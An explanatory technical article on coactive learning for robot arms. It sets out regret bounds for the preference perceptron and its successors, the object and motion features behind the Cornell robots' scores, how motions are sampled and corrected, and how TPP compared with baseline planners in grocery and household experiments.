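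The algorithm keeps track of the region of all weights that fit the answers so far. It picks a point near the region's centre of gravity and recommends the route that would be best if those were the true weights. If the driver takes another route, the answer defines a flat cut through the chosen point, with the true weights on a known side. Any cut through the exact centre of gravity leaves at least 37 percent of the volume on each side, so the algorithm can discard a good share of the region each time. (It enlarges the region slightly before finding the centre, which changes these proportions a little.)

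Gollapudi and colleagues give another algorithm whose total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. But that limit grows as d^d, up to constants in the exponent, where d is the number of features. With ten features, d^d is ten billion.

The cut only requires a route better than the recommendation, not the best one. If a user always closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the best route, the same argument limits the total improvement to the order of d log T, and the total regret to 1/α times that. So coactive feedback without slack is enough for the faster rate. But a single answer worse than the recommendation can put the true weights on the wrong side of a cut, and the algorithm then discards them permanently. The preference perceptron would only take a step in the wrong direction, which later answers can reverse.

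The minimum-improvement requirement also matters. Gollapudi and colleagues study a weaker setting in which the service shows a short list and the user returns something at least as good as the best item on it, possibly that item itself. With lists of two, they construct a case in which every algorithm's total regret grows in proportion to T until it is exponentially large in d. Longer lists help because the user must match the best of more options.

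*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same d log T rate with far less computation. The cutting-plane method keeps a growing list of constraints, so each round takes longer than the last. The newer method adapts the online Newton step, a standard second-order algorithm, and its work per round doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The second-order algorithm from 2015 belongs to the same family, which may explain why ordinary regret fell so quickly in those simulations. Sakaue and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a total regret below the order of d, so the d log T rate can be improved by at most a factor of log T.

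Their main result again assumes that the learner sees the best option every time. They have a second one for people who sometimes choose worse options. If Δ is the total amount by which the person's choices fall short of the best, the regret is at most of the order of

d log T + √(Δ d log T)

However, this regret compares the learner with the person's own choices. In coactive learning, it equals the total improvement the user makes. The regret against the best trajectory is that improvement plus Δ, the total amount by which the user's trajectories fall short of the best. Δ is also the total slack in the perceptron's bound when α is 1, so neither guarantee removes the regret that comes from a user who keeps stopping short.

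The faster rate probably would not matter much for a robot arm. Ignoring constants, √T stays smaller than d log T for a long time when the number of features, d, is large. With natural logarithms, the two become equal after about ten million rounds for 200 features, and after about 75 rounds for the two features in the knife example.

These results strengthen the case for asking people for a better option instead of a rating. Sakaue and colleagues cite a lower bound for learning from noisy scores, under which total regret must grow at least as fast as d√T. Seeing the best option gives the learner more information than a noisy score for the option it proposed.

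### The same rate as optimal demonstrations

Jain and colleagues, citing earlier work by Ratliff and colleagues, claim that their regret bound decays at the same rate as those of algorithms that learn from optimal demonstrations. The claim is about how the bound depends on T, the number of rounds. For a user who always returns the best trajectory, the preference perceptron's bound is 2R‖w\*‖/√T. With a lower α and no slack, the bound still falls as 1/√T but is 1/α times as large. At an α of 0.1, the bound is ten times as large after the same number of rounds, and reaching the same guarantee takes 100 times as many rounds.

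In practice, weaker answers probably increase regret by less than the bound allows. In Shivaswamy and Joachims's web-search simulation, regret was higher with an α of 0.1 than with an α of 1, but by much less than a factor of ten. The simulated user went down the list until they found five pages that improved the ranking enough, and the result was often much better than an α of 0.1 required. In the film simulation, the user returned the worst film that still met the condition, and α had a larger effect.

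The comparison also depends on which algorithm learns from the optimal demonstrations. According to Sakaue and colleagues, a 2017 method by Bärmann and colleagues learns from the difference between the predicted option and the best one, much as the preference perceptron does, and its average regret also falls as 1/√T. The newer methods use the same optimal answers to reach log(T)/T with a fixed number of features. The Cornell robots' algorithm matches the older rate with answers that can be far from the best, as long as the slack averages out to zero.

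## How the score describes knives, liquids and people

The regret bound holds for any list of features, provided that the user's true score is a weighted sum of them. Whether a robot learns anything useful about knives depends on what is in the list. Jain and colleagues split their features into two groups, give each group its own weights, and add the results:

s(x, y) = w_O · φ_O(x, y) + w_E · φ_E(x, y)

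The first product is called the object score here, and the second is called the motion score. The object score depends on where the carried object is relative to the things around it. The motion score depends on how the arm bends, whether the object tilts or shakes, and how close it comes to surfaces and to its goal.

### Linking waypoints to objects

To compute the object score, the robot checks every waypoint against every object in the scene. It links the two if the distance to a collision is below a set threshold or if the object lies beneath the carried one. The links form a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. If the robot carries a cup of water across a table, the graph might link eight waypoints to a laptop and have no other links.

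The robot takes four measurements for each link. Three are the components of the shortest distance to a collision along two horizontal axes and the vertical axis. The fourth is 1 if the object lies below the carried object and 0 otherwise.

With only these measurements, a laptop would count the same as a loaf of bread. The robot therefore also has a list of yes-or-no attributes for each object. With the six example properties in the order heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic, a laptop is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and a glass table is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The formula is

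object score = Σ over links (j, k) Σ over pairs (p, q) l_k^p · l^q · [w_pq · φ(j, k)]

Here φ(j, k) holds the four measurements for the link between waypoint j and object k. The label l_k^p is 1 if object k has attribute p, l^q is 1 if the carried object has attribute q, and w_pq holds the four weights for that pair of attributes. A pair affects the score only when both labels are 1, because otherwise the product is zero.

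Carrying something heavy over something fragile uses different weights from carrying something fragile over something heavy. The 36 pairs have 144 weights in total, and the motion score has another 75, so the robot learns 219 weights. A pair that never comes up in a correction keeps its weights at zero, so nobody has to go through the pairs by hand.

### From water and laptops to coffee and phones

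Suppose an untrained robot carries a plastic cup of water over a laptop and is above it for eight waypoints. The user returns a motion that goes around the laptop, far enough away that no links remain. The water is liquid, and the laptop is both fragile and electronic, so the correction affects two pairs: liquid with fragile, and liquid with electronic. The "below" measurement, added up over the links, drops from 8 to 0. The update therefore lowers its weight by 8 for each pair. (The distances change too, but they can be left out here.)

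Next, the robot has to move a mug of coffee past a phone, and it has never handled either. Coffee is hot and liquid, and the phone is fragile and electronic. The robot has learned nothing about hot things, but it has learned about liquids, so each waypoint above the phone lowers the score by 16 points. The user doesn't have to repeat the lesson about water. If the robot then picks up a cereal box, the object score is zero wherever the box goes, because the box has none of the six attributes.

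The same correction can also penalize things the user never meant to penalize. A glass table is fragile, so each waypoint with water above it now lowers the score by 8 points, though people often put water on glass tables. One correction doesn't show whether the user was worried about the laptop because it was electronic or because it was fragile. If the user made a second correction that sent the water across the glass table, the weight for liquid with fragile would rise and the weight for liquid with electronic would stay the same.

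Yes-or-no labels also leave out degrees, so a full mug and a mug with one mouthful left are both labeled liquid. The formula pairs single attributes, so the penalty for hot coffee near a phone is the sum of the penalties for something hot and something liquid, even if a user thinks the combination is worse than that.

### How a person enters the graph

None of the six attributes describes a person, and Jain and colleagues never state how they encode one. They give the six only as an example, so their robots may have used a longer list. The person probably did count as an object with at least one attribute. In their 2013 tests, the object score alone ranked motions better than their rule-based planner did on tasks with a person nearby. That would be surprising if the person had no attributes, although other objects in those scenes may explain part of the result.

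If an engineer labels people as fragile, the pair of sharp with fragile covers both a knife near a customer and a knife near a carton of eggs. A user who let the knife pass close to the eggs would then also be teaching the robot to pass the knife close to people. A separate "person" attribute avoids this. It raises the number of pairs from 36 to 49, but only 6 of the 13 new pairs, with 24 weights, would be used because the arm never carries people.

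With either label, the person is a single object, and the robot measures the distance to the nearest part of the body. A knife 20 centimetres to the side of a hand gets the same object score as one 20 centimetres to the side of a face. The measurements also leave out the direction of the blade. In the checkout example from Jain and colleagues, the user both moved and turned the knife, so the object score would mostly reflect the move.

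### The 75 features of the motion

For the motion score, the robot divides each trajectory into three parts of equal duration and measures each part separately, because the requirements can change during the motion. For instance, an object may have to come close to obstacles when the arm sets it down, but not before.

| Group | Features per third | Features for the whole motion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
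| Arm posture | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| Orientation and shaking of the object | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| Distance to surfaces and goal | 4 | 8 | 20 |

The posture features describe where the wrist and elbow are relative to the shoulder: how far out, how far round and how high. Jain and colleagues record the largest and smallest values of each in every third of the motion. Because joints can lock near the limits of the arm's reach, they also record where the elbow is when the gripper is farthest out, farthest round and highest. These features let the robot learn to avoid contorted postures. Jain and colleagues count nine posture features, which doesn't quite match their description. The largest and smallest values of three coordinates for two joints make 12 numbers, but they count them as 6.

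For orientation, the robot compares the object's tilt with its tilt at the goal and stores the cosine of the largest difference. A cup that stays upright gets 1, and a cup whose largest tilt is 60 degrees before it ends upright gets 0.5.

Shaking is harder to measure, because a mug that goes up and down three times may start, finish and tilt the same way as one that travels smoothly. The robot uses a spectrogram, a chart that shows how much of a movement is slow and how much is fast at each moment. Lifting a mug by 20 centimetres over three seconds appears at the low-frequency end of the chart, while a half-centimetre tremor ten times a second appears at the high-frequency end. The robot makes one chart for each of the three directions of movement and one for the tilt. It then averages the strength of the low frequencies and of the high frequencies separately in each chart, which gives eight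 numbers for each third of the movement. If a user returns a steadier motion, the high-frequency numbers go down, and the update lowers their weights.

The last group covers the object's surroundings. For each third of the trajectory, the robot stores the object's smallest height above the surface below and its smallest distances to the table, to the goal and, horizontally, to the surrounding surfaces. It also averages the horizontal and vertical distances over the whole trajectory. Six more features come from a spectrogram of the object's height above the surface below. Jain and colleagues included these so that the robot could distinguish a cup that barely clears the edge of a table from one that rises first and then comes down.

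### Lessons that reach too far

The motion score doesn't use attributes. If a user keeps correcting a tilted cup of water, the weight on staying upright goes up for everything the robot carries. A sealed cereal box then also scores higher when upright, so the robot may contort its arm to keep it that way. Similarly, people want an egg carton close to the table because eggs are fragile, but height above the table is part of the motion score, so the robot would also learn to keep a box of tissues low.

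Measuring tilt against the final orientation causes a more serious problem in pouring, because a bottle finishes a pour on its side, at about 90 degrees. In a good pour, the bottle is still upright in the middle third, so the cosine is 0. If the bottle has already tipped over by then, the cosine is close to 1 and the water has spilled. Pouring therefore requires a negative weight on this feature, while carrying a cup requires a positive one, so no single set of these weights could serve both tasks. Jain and colleagues introduce their score as a model for each task, and when they start the robot with weights from earlier tasks, they use similar tasks.

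The features also differ greatly in size. If the user's first correction had both taken the water around the laptop and straightened a cup that was tipping by 60 degrees in the middle third, the two "below" weights would drop by 8 each, but the weight on the cosine would rise by only 0.5. Suppose the robot then has only two motions to choose from in a cramped kitchen. One keeps the cup upright but crosses the laptop for a single waypoint, and the other avoids the laptop but tips the cup by 60 degrees. Ignoring all other features, the upright motion scores −16 + 0.5 = −15.5 and the tipping one scores 0.25, so the robot picks the tipping motion and spills the water. If the user returned the upright motion every time, the robot would need eight corrections before ranking it first.

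This happens because the "below" feature counts waypoints and can reach the dozens, while a cosine never exceeds 1. Storing the same path with twice as many waypoints would also double the count. Dividing the count by the number of waypoints would help with both problems, but Jain and colleagues don't describe doing this.

### What happens out of range

The threshold for links causes a stranger problem. Jain and colleagues give no figure for it, so this example assumes half a metre. If the robot carries a knife past a customer standing directly to one side, only one distance matters and nothing lies below the knife. A waypoint within half a metre of the customer adds the weight times the distance to the score, while one farther away adds zero because it has no link.

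The customer wants the knife farther away, ideally out of range. The table shows how much one waypoint adds to the score under different weights.

| Weight | 0.1 m away | 0.4 m away | 0.8 m away (no link) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on distance | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −1 on distance | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −1 on (0.5 − distance) | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |

With a positive weight on distance, a waypoint 0.4 metres from the customer correctly scores higher than one at 0.1 metres, but both score higher than one out of range. The robot would also raise its score by lingering near the customer, since every extra waypoint within range adds to the sum. With a negative weight, a waypoint out of range scores highest, but one at 0.1 metres scores higher than one at 0.4. No single weight on distance puts all three in the right order. A waypoint where the knife touches the customer also adds zero, the same as one across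 the room.

The customer's corrections then work against each other. Suppose the robot has three motions, each with ten waypoints near the customer, at 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8 metres. It starts with a weight of zero and shows the closest motion, and the customer returns the one at 0.4. The distances now add up to 4 instead of 1, so the weight becomes 3. The robot proposes the motion at 0.4 metres, and the customer, who wants still more room, returns the one at 0.8. That motion has no links, so the sum falls from 4 to 0 and the weight becomes −1. The robot now correctly proposes 0.8 metres. But in a narrow aisle where every motion passes within half a metre, it would choose 0.1 over 0.4, even though the customer had twice asked it to keep farther away.

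The other features fix some of this. For objects underneath, the "below" measurement adds a fixed amount per link, which is why the water and laptop example worked. The motion score includes horizontal distance to the surroundings with no cut-off, so a large enough weight there could restore the right order for the knife, assuming the robot treats a person as a surface. In the narrow aisle, increasing the distance from 0.1 to 0.4 metres lowers the object score by 3 points. If the smallest horizontal distance in one third of the motion has to offset this alone, its weight must be more than 10. But that weight applies to everything, so the robot would keep the cereal box away from the wall too.

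The last row of the table gives a better repair, in which the robot measures how far the knife has come inside the threshold. This distance shrinks to zero at half a metre, so there is no jump. In the example with three motions, the customer's first correction would set the weight to −3, and the robot would go straight to 0.8 metres. The Cornell robots did well on tasks with people nearby, so either the motion score compensated or the program they ran differed from the printed formula.

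### Who tells the robot that eggs are fragile

Someone has to supply these labels. Jain and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the environment, both for their own method and for those they compare it with. They suggest that in practice a robot could get the labels from an algorithm that identifies objects in three-dimensional scans of a room. For the experiments, though, the researchers defined the attributes by hand, according to *RoboBrain* (2014), which calls this "very challenging and time-consuming".

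That paper presents a knowledge base for robots, with about 44,000 concepts and 98,000 relations drawn from research projects and internet sources such as Wikipedia. A robot about to move an egg carton can query the knowledge base for the carton's attributes. The researchers ran the coactive algorithm without attributes, with attributes from a single source called OpenCyc, and with attributes from the whole knowledge base. The robot ranked motions best with the whole knowledge base, which covered more attributes than OpenCyc. The comparison leaves out the hand-made labels, so it doesn't show how close the automatic ones came to them.

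A robot can look up an object's name to learn that it is fragile if it is an egg, since all eggs are, but not to learn whether a particular mug is full or a kettle has just boiled. A robot built today could ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, but a picture of a closed box won't show how heavy it is.

If a knife isn't labelled as sharp, every pair involving sharpness has a zero in it, and the robot computes the knife's object score as if it were a cereal box, no matter how many corrections users have made with other knives. New corrections with the mislabelled knife don't change the weights of those pairs either, only the motion score and the weights of attributes the robot does recognise. The regret bound assumes that the user's true score is a weighted sum of the features the robot computes, which is no longer the case. Jain and colleagues leave uncertain attributes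 to future research, and expect both the update and its guarantees to change.

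## How motions are sampled and how a user returns a better one

A robot that can score any trajectory still has to find one with a high score, and it can't check them all. Jain and colleagues point out that the space of trajectories is continuous, so a robot can move a knife past a customer in infinitely many ways. Even if an engineer divided each joint's range into 100 fixed positions, a seven-joint arm would have 100 trillion possible configurations at every waypoint.

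The Cornell robots sample a limited set of trajectories and pick the best of those, because they can't simply build the best possible trajectory one piece at a time. A satnav can find the shortest route without listing every route because a route's length is the sum of the lengths of its roads. The robot's object score is also a sum, taken over waypoints, but much of the motion score isn't. For example, the largest tilt in the middle third of a motion depends on all the waypoints in that third.

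### Growing a tree of arm postures

The robots sample motions with a rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, a planning method from Steven LaValle and James Kuffner. The tree begins with the arm's starting configuration. The planner repeatedly picks a random configuration, finds the closest one already in the tree, and takes a short step from there toward the random one. If the arm would hit nothing on the way, the planner adds the configuration where the step ends to the tree. Once a branch comes close enough to the goal, the planner traces it back to the start, and the configurations along it become the waypoints.

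The tree spreads quickly because a random point in unexplored space is usually closest to a branch at the edge of that space. In a fraction of the steps, called the goal bias, the planner picks the goal instead of a random configuration, which makes the tree grow toward the goal. When this is too slow, Jain and colleagues switch to a bidirectional version that grows one tree from the start and another from the goal until they meet.

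The planner checks only for collisions and never uses the learned score, so whether the set includes a good motion is partly luck. If one sampled motion in 20 gives the customer enough room, ten independent samples have a 40 percent chance of including such a motion, and 50 have a 92 percent chance.

Those figures are too optimistic if the samples resemble each other, which they often do. If there is an easy way across the counter, many trees will find it. Jain and colleagues therefore add imaginary obstacles to the planner's model of the scene. A box beside the customer, for instance, would force the planner to go around it. They also set the goal bias at random, since a tree with a strong bias grows more directly toward the goal than one with a weak bias. To keep the planner from returning the same path again, they put obstacles on the waypoints of trajectories it has already found.

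These tricks make the paths differ, but not necessarily in ways that matter to the user. Someone moving a cup of water wants to see motions that keep the cup upright, but random joint angles will probably tilt it in most samples, whichever way the arm goes around the box.

### The full loop

Once the robot has its samples, it only has to sort them by score. Jain and colleagues call the complete procedure the Trajectory Preference Perceptron, or TPP:

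1. Set the object weights w_O and the motion weights w_E to zero.
2. Receive a context x.
3. Sample a set of trajectories for that context.
4. Propose the trajectory y with the highest score.
5. Receive the user's trajectory ȳ.
6. Add φ_O(x, ȳ) − φ_O(x, y) to w_O, and φ_E(x, ȳ) − φ_E(x, y) to w_E.
7. Go back to step 2.

The robot draws a new sample in every round, even for the same task. The published algorithm keeps the weights but not the trajectories that users returned, so if a customer shows the robot an excellent way to carry a knife, the planner has to find a similar motion by itself the next time.

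### Choosing from a list

Users preview the motions in a simulator, OpenRAVE, because an untrained robot's first proposal could carry the knife within a centimetre of the customer. The simulator also lets them compare several motions without waiting for a real arm to return to its starting position each time. A preview probably hides some faults, though, since a gap that looks wide enough on a screen may feel too small next to a real blade.

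In re-ranking, a touch screen shows the robot's top-ranked motions (five in the grocery system). The user watches them in ranked order and clicks on the first one that is better than the top one. With an egg carton, for example, the user might click on the second motion because it keeps the eggs upright and close to the table. The clicked motion becomes ȳ in the update, and the top one is y. The user only has to compare motions and doesn't need to know how to move a robot arm.

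Stopping at the first better motion saves time, but the user may miss a much better one later in the list. Suppose five motions have true scores of 0.55, 0.50, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.80, in the robot's order. A user who clicks on the third gains 0.05. Watching two more and clicking on the best would gain 0.40. Jain and colleagues tested both ways of clicking, along with a version where the user picks the best of five random motions, which simulates a robot that can't practically search for its top motions. The robot also learned from the random motions, but it needed more rounds to reach the same quality. The researchers attribute this to less informative feedback, which makes sense because once the robot has learned something, its top five will usually include better motions than a random five.

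Re-ranking can't improve the robot's weights when every motion on the list is bad and the robot has already ranked them correctly. If all five pass within 20 centimetres of the customer and the top one leaves the most room, the user has no better motion to select. The update is zero, and the robot starts the next round with the same weights. A longer list would help if the planner had found a good motion and the robot had ranked it tenth. If the planner never found one, the user has to wait for a new sample that contains one or supply a motion from outside the sample.

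### Moving a waypoint by hand

On Baxter, the user can supply a better motion by moving the arm by hand. Gripping the robot's wrist switches on its zero-force gravity-compensation mode, which makes the arm light enough to steer. Jain and colleagues call this zero-G feedback. In one of their examples, the robot plans to carry a knife through waypoints 1, 2 and 4, but waypoint 2 is too close to a flower. The user moves the arm from waypoint 2 to a better position, waypoint 3, and the corrected motion goes through 1, 3 and 4.

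Zero-G feedback takes more effort than a click, but the user only has to set the arm's posture for one moment of the motion. In keyframe teaching, which Akgun and colleagues tested, an expert demonstrates a whole sequence of good postures, or waypoints, whereas with zero-G feedback the user can improve just one waypoint.

Jain and colleagues recommend zero-G feedback when an untrained robot is getting started, when the listed motions are all bad, or when the top motion is fine except for a small error. Re-ranking would be awkward in the last case because the user would have to find another motion that fixes the error without adding a new one.

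However, the update needs the features of a whole trajectory, and the Cornell papers don't explain how the robot connects the moved waypoint to its neighbors. Connecting them with straight lines could leave a sharp corner in the motion. Replanning the path on both sides would avoid the corner but could change parts of the motion that the user was happy with. The perceptron learns from all the differences between the two trajectories, so the connection method affects what it learns.

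The PR2's hardware doesn't permit zero-G feedback, so Jain and colleagues built a substitute in Rviz, a 3D robot display program. If the robot plans to move a bowl of water through a bad waypoint, the user drags that waypoint to a better place with on-screen handles. This serves the same purposes as zero-G feedback and keeps the user away from the moving arm. But users found it harder to set the joints as they wanted in the simulator than on a real robot. The method also requires experience with Rviz, which is a serious drawback for a household robot because few owners will have used such software.

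### Corrections that the robot already agrees with

A step in the regret proof by Shivaswamy and Joachims requires the returned trajectory to score no higher than the proposed one under the robot's current weights. This holds for re-ranking, where both trajectories come from the list the robot has just sorted. It can fail when the user moves a waypoint by hand or on a screen, because the robot only compares sampled trajectories and the corrected one may be outside the sample. Jain and colleagues nevertheless state the inequality as a fact about their robots.

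This can happen in the knife example. After the first correction, the weights were (0.3, −0.2), which gave C a score of 0.16 and B a score of −0.02. Suppose the planner finds A and B but not C in the next round. The robot proposes B, and the customer moves the arm to C. C scores 0.18 higher than B under the robot's own weights, so the robot would have proposed C if the planner had found it.

To see what this does to the guarantee, let e_t be the amount by which the returned trajectory outscores the proposed one in round t under the current weights, or zero if it doesn't. The squared length of the weight vector now satisfies

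‖new w‖² ≤ ‖w‖² + 2e_t + 4R²

where the original proof had no e_t. Adding up T rounds from a start at zero gives

‖w‖ ≤ √(4R²T + 2 × the sum of the excesses e_t)

The rest of the proof works as before, so

average regret ≤ (sum of the slacks)/(αT) + ‖w\*‖ √(4R²T + 2 × the sum of the excesses)/(αT)

If no excess is ever larger than some fixed number E, the second term is at most

‖w\*‖ √(4R² + 2E)/(α√T)

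and the bound still shrinks as 1/√T when there is no slack. The cost is small for a small E. With R equal to 1 and E equal to 0.5, the second term is 12 percent larger than before, and the robot needs 25 percent more rounds for the same guarantee.

The excess is a product of the weights and the change in features, so it can grow with the weights. Suppose it always equals c times the length of the weight vector, for some fixed c. Once the weights are large, the squared length grows by about 2c‖w‖ per round, so the length grows by about c per round. The term that previously shrank as 1/√T then levels off at c‖w\*‖/α.

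The average regret can also fail to shrink in this way. Suppose an untrained robot faces the same task in every round, the planner only finds B, and the customer moves the arm to C each time. Every update adds (0.4, −0.3) to the weights, so after 100 rounds they are (40, −30). This vector has a length of 50, while the limit in the original proof is 20. The robot has scored C above B since the first correction, but it can't propose a motion that the planner doesn't find. The customer loses 0.25 in every round, so the average regret stays at 0.25.

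A real planner would probably find something like C eventually, but the oversized weights would still slow learning. If it then found both C and the slightly longer motion D, the robot would prefer D, because its weight on shortness is −30 even though the customer likes short paths. Each correction from D to C raises that weight by only 0.1, so the customer would have to make about 300 corrections, compared with three in the earlier version of this example.

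### Two repairs

The robot could skip the update whenever the returned trajectory already scores higher than its own proposal. The original bound would then hold only for the rounds with an update. In the skipped rounds, the robot and the customer agreed on which motion was better, so the weights weren't the problem. An engineer could use the skipped rounds as evidence that the planner needs more samples.

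Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) describe another repair in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*. They study problems such as planning a salesperson's tour of many cities, where the computer can't find the best answer and the expert improves its answer through a series of small edits. Their proof also requires the learner to score the expert's answer below its own. To ensure this, they suggest that the learner observe every edit and learn from the last version that it doesn't score above its own answer. Such a version always exists if the learner's answer was locally optimal, meaning that no single edit would have raised its score.

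For an arm, the robot could record the customer's correction as a series of small movements and learn from the last suitable point. But there may be no such point, because a path from a random tree usually isn't locally optimal. With weights of (0.3, −0.2), for example, a small move from B toward C raises the score. The robot would first have to adjust its proposal until no small change raised the score.

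Goetschalckx and colleagues also count the edits an expert has to make, which may matter more than regret to people correcting a robot. If each edit improves the answer by at least κ, the ordinary perceptron needs at most 2R‖w\*‖/(κ√T) edits per round on average. A variant that multiplies each update by the number of edits the expert made needs at most 4R²‖w\*‖²/κ² edits in total, however many rounds there are. Both bounds assume that the learner scores the expert's final answer below its own. When the learner has to learn from an earlier version, the bounds still limit how often the expert has to step in, but not how many edits the expert makes.

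The variant did best in simulated path planning and in planning tours for one traveling salesperson. With several salespeople, it did best when the learner lacked one of the features the expert used, and worst when the learner had them all. On a robot, the variant would give extra weight to the rounds in which the user had to move several waypoints.

### The best motion in the sample

Sampling also changes what a low regret means. The definition compares the proposed trajectory with the best one, but the robot can only choose from its sample. The true shortfall therefore has two parts:

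(best possible − best in the sample) + (best in the sample − proposed)

Learning better weights can reduce only the second part. If the planner always finds A and B but never C, and the customer only re-ranks, a trained robot proposes B every time. It then has zero regret against the best sampled motion but a regret of 0.25 per round against C.

The theorem still holds if the comparison is with C, but the slack must then include the difference. The customer can't improve on B from the list, so every round falls short of the required gain by α × 0.25. The bound divides this shortfall by α, which restores the full 0.25. A claim that a robot's regret approaches zero therefore means little unless readers know which set of motions the best one comes from.

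More varied samples reduce the first part. Corrections by hand also reduce it if the robot keeps the corrected motions as candidates for later rounds. Keeping them would help most at a checkout, where the counter stays the same. In a home, a stored motion might run into a chair someone has moved.

### Handing the score to an optimizer

Once the robot has learned a score, it doesn't have to rely on random paths. Jain and colleagues note that it could pass the learned cost (the score with its sign reversed), or an approximation of it, to a planner that searches for good trajectories directly. One such planner, CHOMP, starts with a complete path and repeatedly shifts the waypoints to lower the cost. Another, RRT\*, grows a random tree and reroutes its branches when it finds lower-cost connections.

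The approximation matters because the Cornell score doesn't suit either planner well. CHOMP relies on how a small shift in a waypoint changes the cost, but the feature for passing above a laptop is either 0 or 1 and changes only when the cup crosses the laptop's edge. RRT\* works with costs that add up along the path, but the largest tilt and the shaking features don't. An engineer would have to replace these features with smoother or simpler ones, and the optimizer would then find the best motion for a slightly different score.

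An optimizer would also exploit any error in the weights more fully than a random sampler does. With weights of (0.3, −0.2), longer paths score higher. This did little harm when the robot had only a few ordinary motions to choose from, but an optimizer could keep lengthening the path until something else stopped it. Suppose it reaches an absurdly long detour with C's clearance of 0.8 and a shortness of 0. The true score of that motion is only 0.8.

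The robot could at least learn easily from the detour, because if the customer returned C, a single correction would raise the weight on shortness from −0.2 to 0.2.

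## What the grocery and household experiments found

The Cornell researchers compared methods by having each one rank robot motions that experts had rated. They also had a few students train the robots in person.

### Tasks and ratings

The experiments used 35 household tasks for PR2 and 16 pick-and-place tasks at a checkout for Baxter. Jain and colleagues divided both sets into three groups. Manipulation-centred tasks depend mainly on how the arm handles the object, as in pouring water or moving a flower vase. Environment-centred tasks also depend on nearby objects, as when the arm moves water past a laptop. In human-centred tasks, a person is close by while the robot moves something like a knife, a hot coffee or a bowl of water.

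Of the 35 household tasks, 20 are manipulation-centred, 8 environment-centred and 7 human-centred. Only two tasks involve a sharp object near a person. Each test began after the robot had gripped the object, and the researchers cluttered the scenes so that a simple straight path wouldn't work.

Experts rated 1,300 checkout motions and 2,100 household motions from 1 to 5, which averages to about 81 motions per checkout task and 60 per household task. The expert who rated the household motions didn't know which features the robot used, so couldn't favour motions that suited them. The learning robot never received the ratings, which were used only to evaluate it.

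The robot received re-ranking feedback. In each round, it got the first motion on its list that was better than the one at the top. The papers don't make clear who decided what was better. Twenty rounds on 35 tasks take up to 700 clicks for each version of each algorithm, so the researchers may well have simulated the clicks from the ratings. If they did, every click was correct by the same standard they later used to score the robot, and the feedback was more consistent than real users would give.

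### Scoring a ranked list

To measure how well a robot ranks motions, Jain and colleagues use normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, a standard measure for search engines. It rewards a list for putting highly rated items near the top. For the first k items,

DCG@k = the sum over positions i from 1 to k of l_i / log₂(i + 1)

where l_i is the expert's rating of the motion at position i. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG@k, which is 1 for a perfect list.

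Suppose a task has five motions rated 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the robot's top three have ratings of 3, 5 and 1, in that order. The first position counts in full, the second is divided by 1.585 and the third by 2, so

DCG@3 = 3 + 5/1.585 + 1/2 = 6.65

The best order would give 5 + 4/1.585 + 3/2 = 9.02, so nDCG@3 is 6.65/9.02, or 0.74. nDCG@1 counts only the top motion, so it is 3/5, or 0.6.

Jain and colleagues recommend nDCG@1 for a robot that carries out its first choice without asking, and nDCG@3 for one with a human supervisor. Both scores are always above zero because the lowest rating is 1. If the best motion in a task is rated 5, a robot that proposes a motion rated 1 still gets an nDCG@1 of 0.2.

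### The competitors

Neither the geometric planner nor the manual planner learns. The geometric planner searches only for a path without collisions. The manual planner adds hand-written preferences, such as keeping a glass of water upright.

The third competitor is based on maximum margin planning, a method of learning by demonstration that looks for weights that make an expert's trajectory score higher than every other trajectory by a margin. The margin is larger for trajectories that differ more from the expert's. The Cornell researchers had no expert trajectories, so they built an online version, MMP-online, that treats each trajectory the user returns as if it were the best one. It retrains on all the feedback so far after every round.

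In the example with the knife and the customer, this fails after two corrections. The robot shows A, which passes close to the customer, and the customer returns B, which leaves more room. The preference perceptron learns that B is better than A. MMP-online is also trained to score B above C, the wide path that the customer would have liked most. Suppose the robot then proposes B, and this time the customer thinks of C and returns it. MMP-online now has one example in which B must score higher than C and another in which C must score higher than B, on the same counter, so no weights can satisfy both. The perceptron's examples don't conflict, because B is better than A and C is better than B.

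The number of false comparisons grows with the number of motions. If a customer returns the tenth best of 60 motions, MMP-online learns 50 true comparisons and nine false ones, and it keeps the false ones in its training set permanently. Jain and colleagues gave MMP-online an unfair advantage by choosing in hindsight how strictly it fits its examples, but the contradictions remained.

### Results over twenty rounds

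The table gives each method's nDCG@1, averaged over 20 rounds. TPP is the Cornell group's algorithm. Both learning methods started from zero on every task.

| Setting | Tasks | TPP | Manual rules | MMP-online | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Manipulation-centred | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Checkout | Environment-centred | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Checkout | Human-centred | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
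| Checkout | Mean | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Household | Manipulation-centred | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Household | Environment-centred | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Household | Human-centred | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Household | Mean | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

If the best motion in each checkout task had a rating of 5, TPP's first choices would average about 4.5, the manual planner's 2.9 and the geometric planner's 2.0. TPP's mean score of 0.89 includes the early rounds, when the robot had learned little. If its first proposal on a task scored 0.40, for example, the other 19 would have to average about 0.92 to produce that mean.

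The widest gap is in the checkout tasks with a person nearby, where TPP scored 0.90 and the manual planner 0.33. But the manual planner scored only 0.02 higher than the geometric planner, which ignores people, so its rules can't have done much to protect the customer. An existing planner that kept robots at a distance from people would have been a stronger baseline. In the checkout tasks with eggs and other delicate surroundings, the manual planner scored 0.77.

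(The journal account puts the manual planner's household average at 0.44 for nDCG@3. According to its own table, 0.44 is the nDCG@1 and the nDCG@3 is 0.48.)

MMP-online did well in one group, the manipulation-centred household tasks, where it scored 0.83. In both sets of human-centred tasks it was barely better than the geometric planner, or no better at all. These results show how a method built for optimal answers performs when it gets partial improvements instead. Jain and colleagues take them as a sign that margin planning is sensitive to imperfect demonstrations, which is a fair description of the algorithm, although the test involved no demonstrations.

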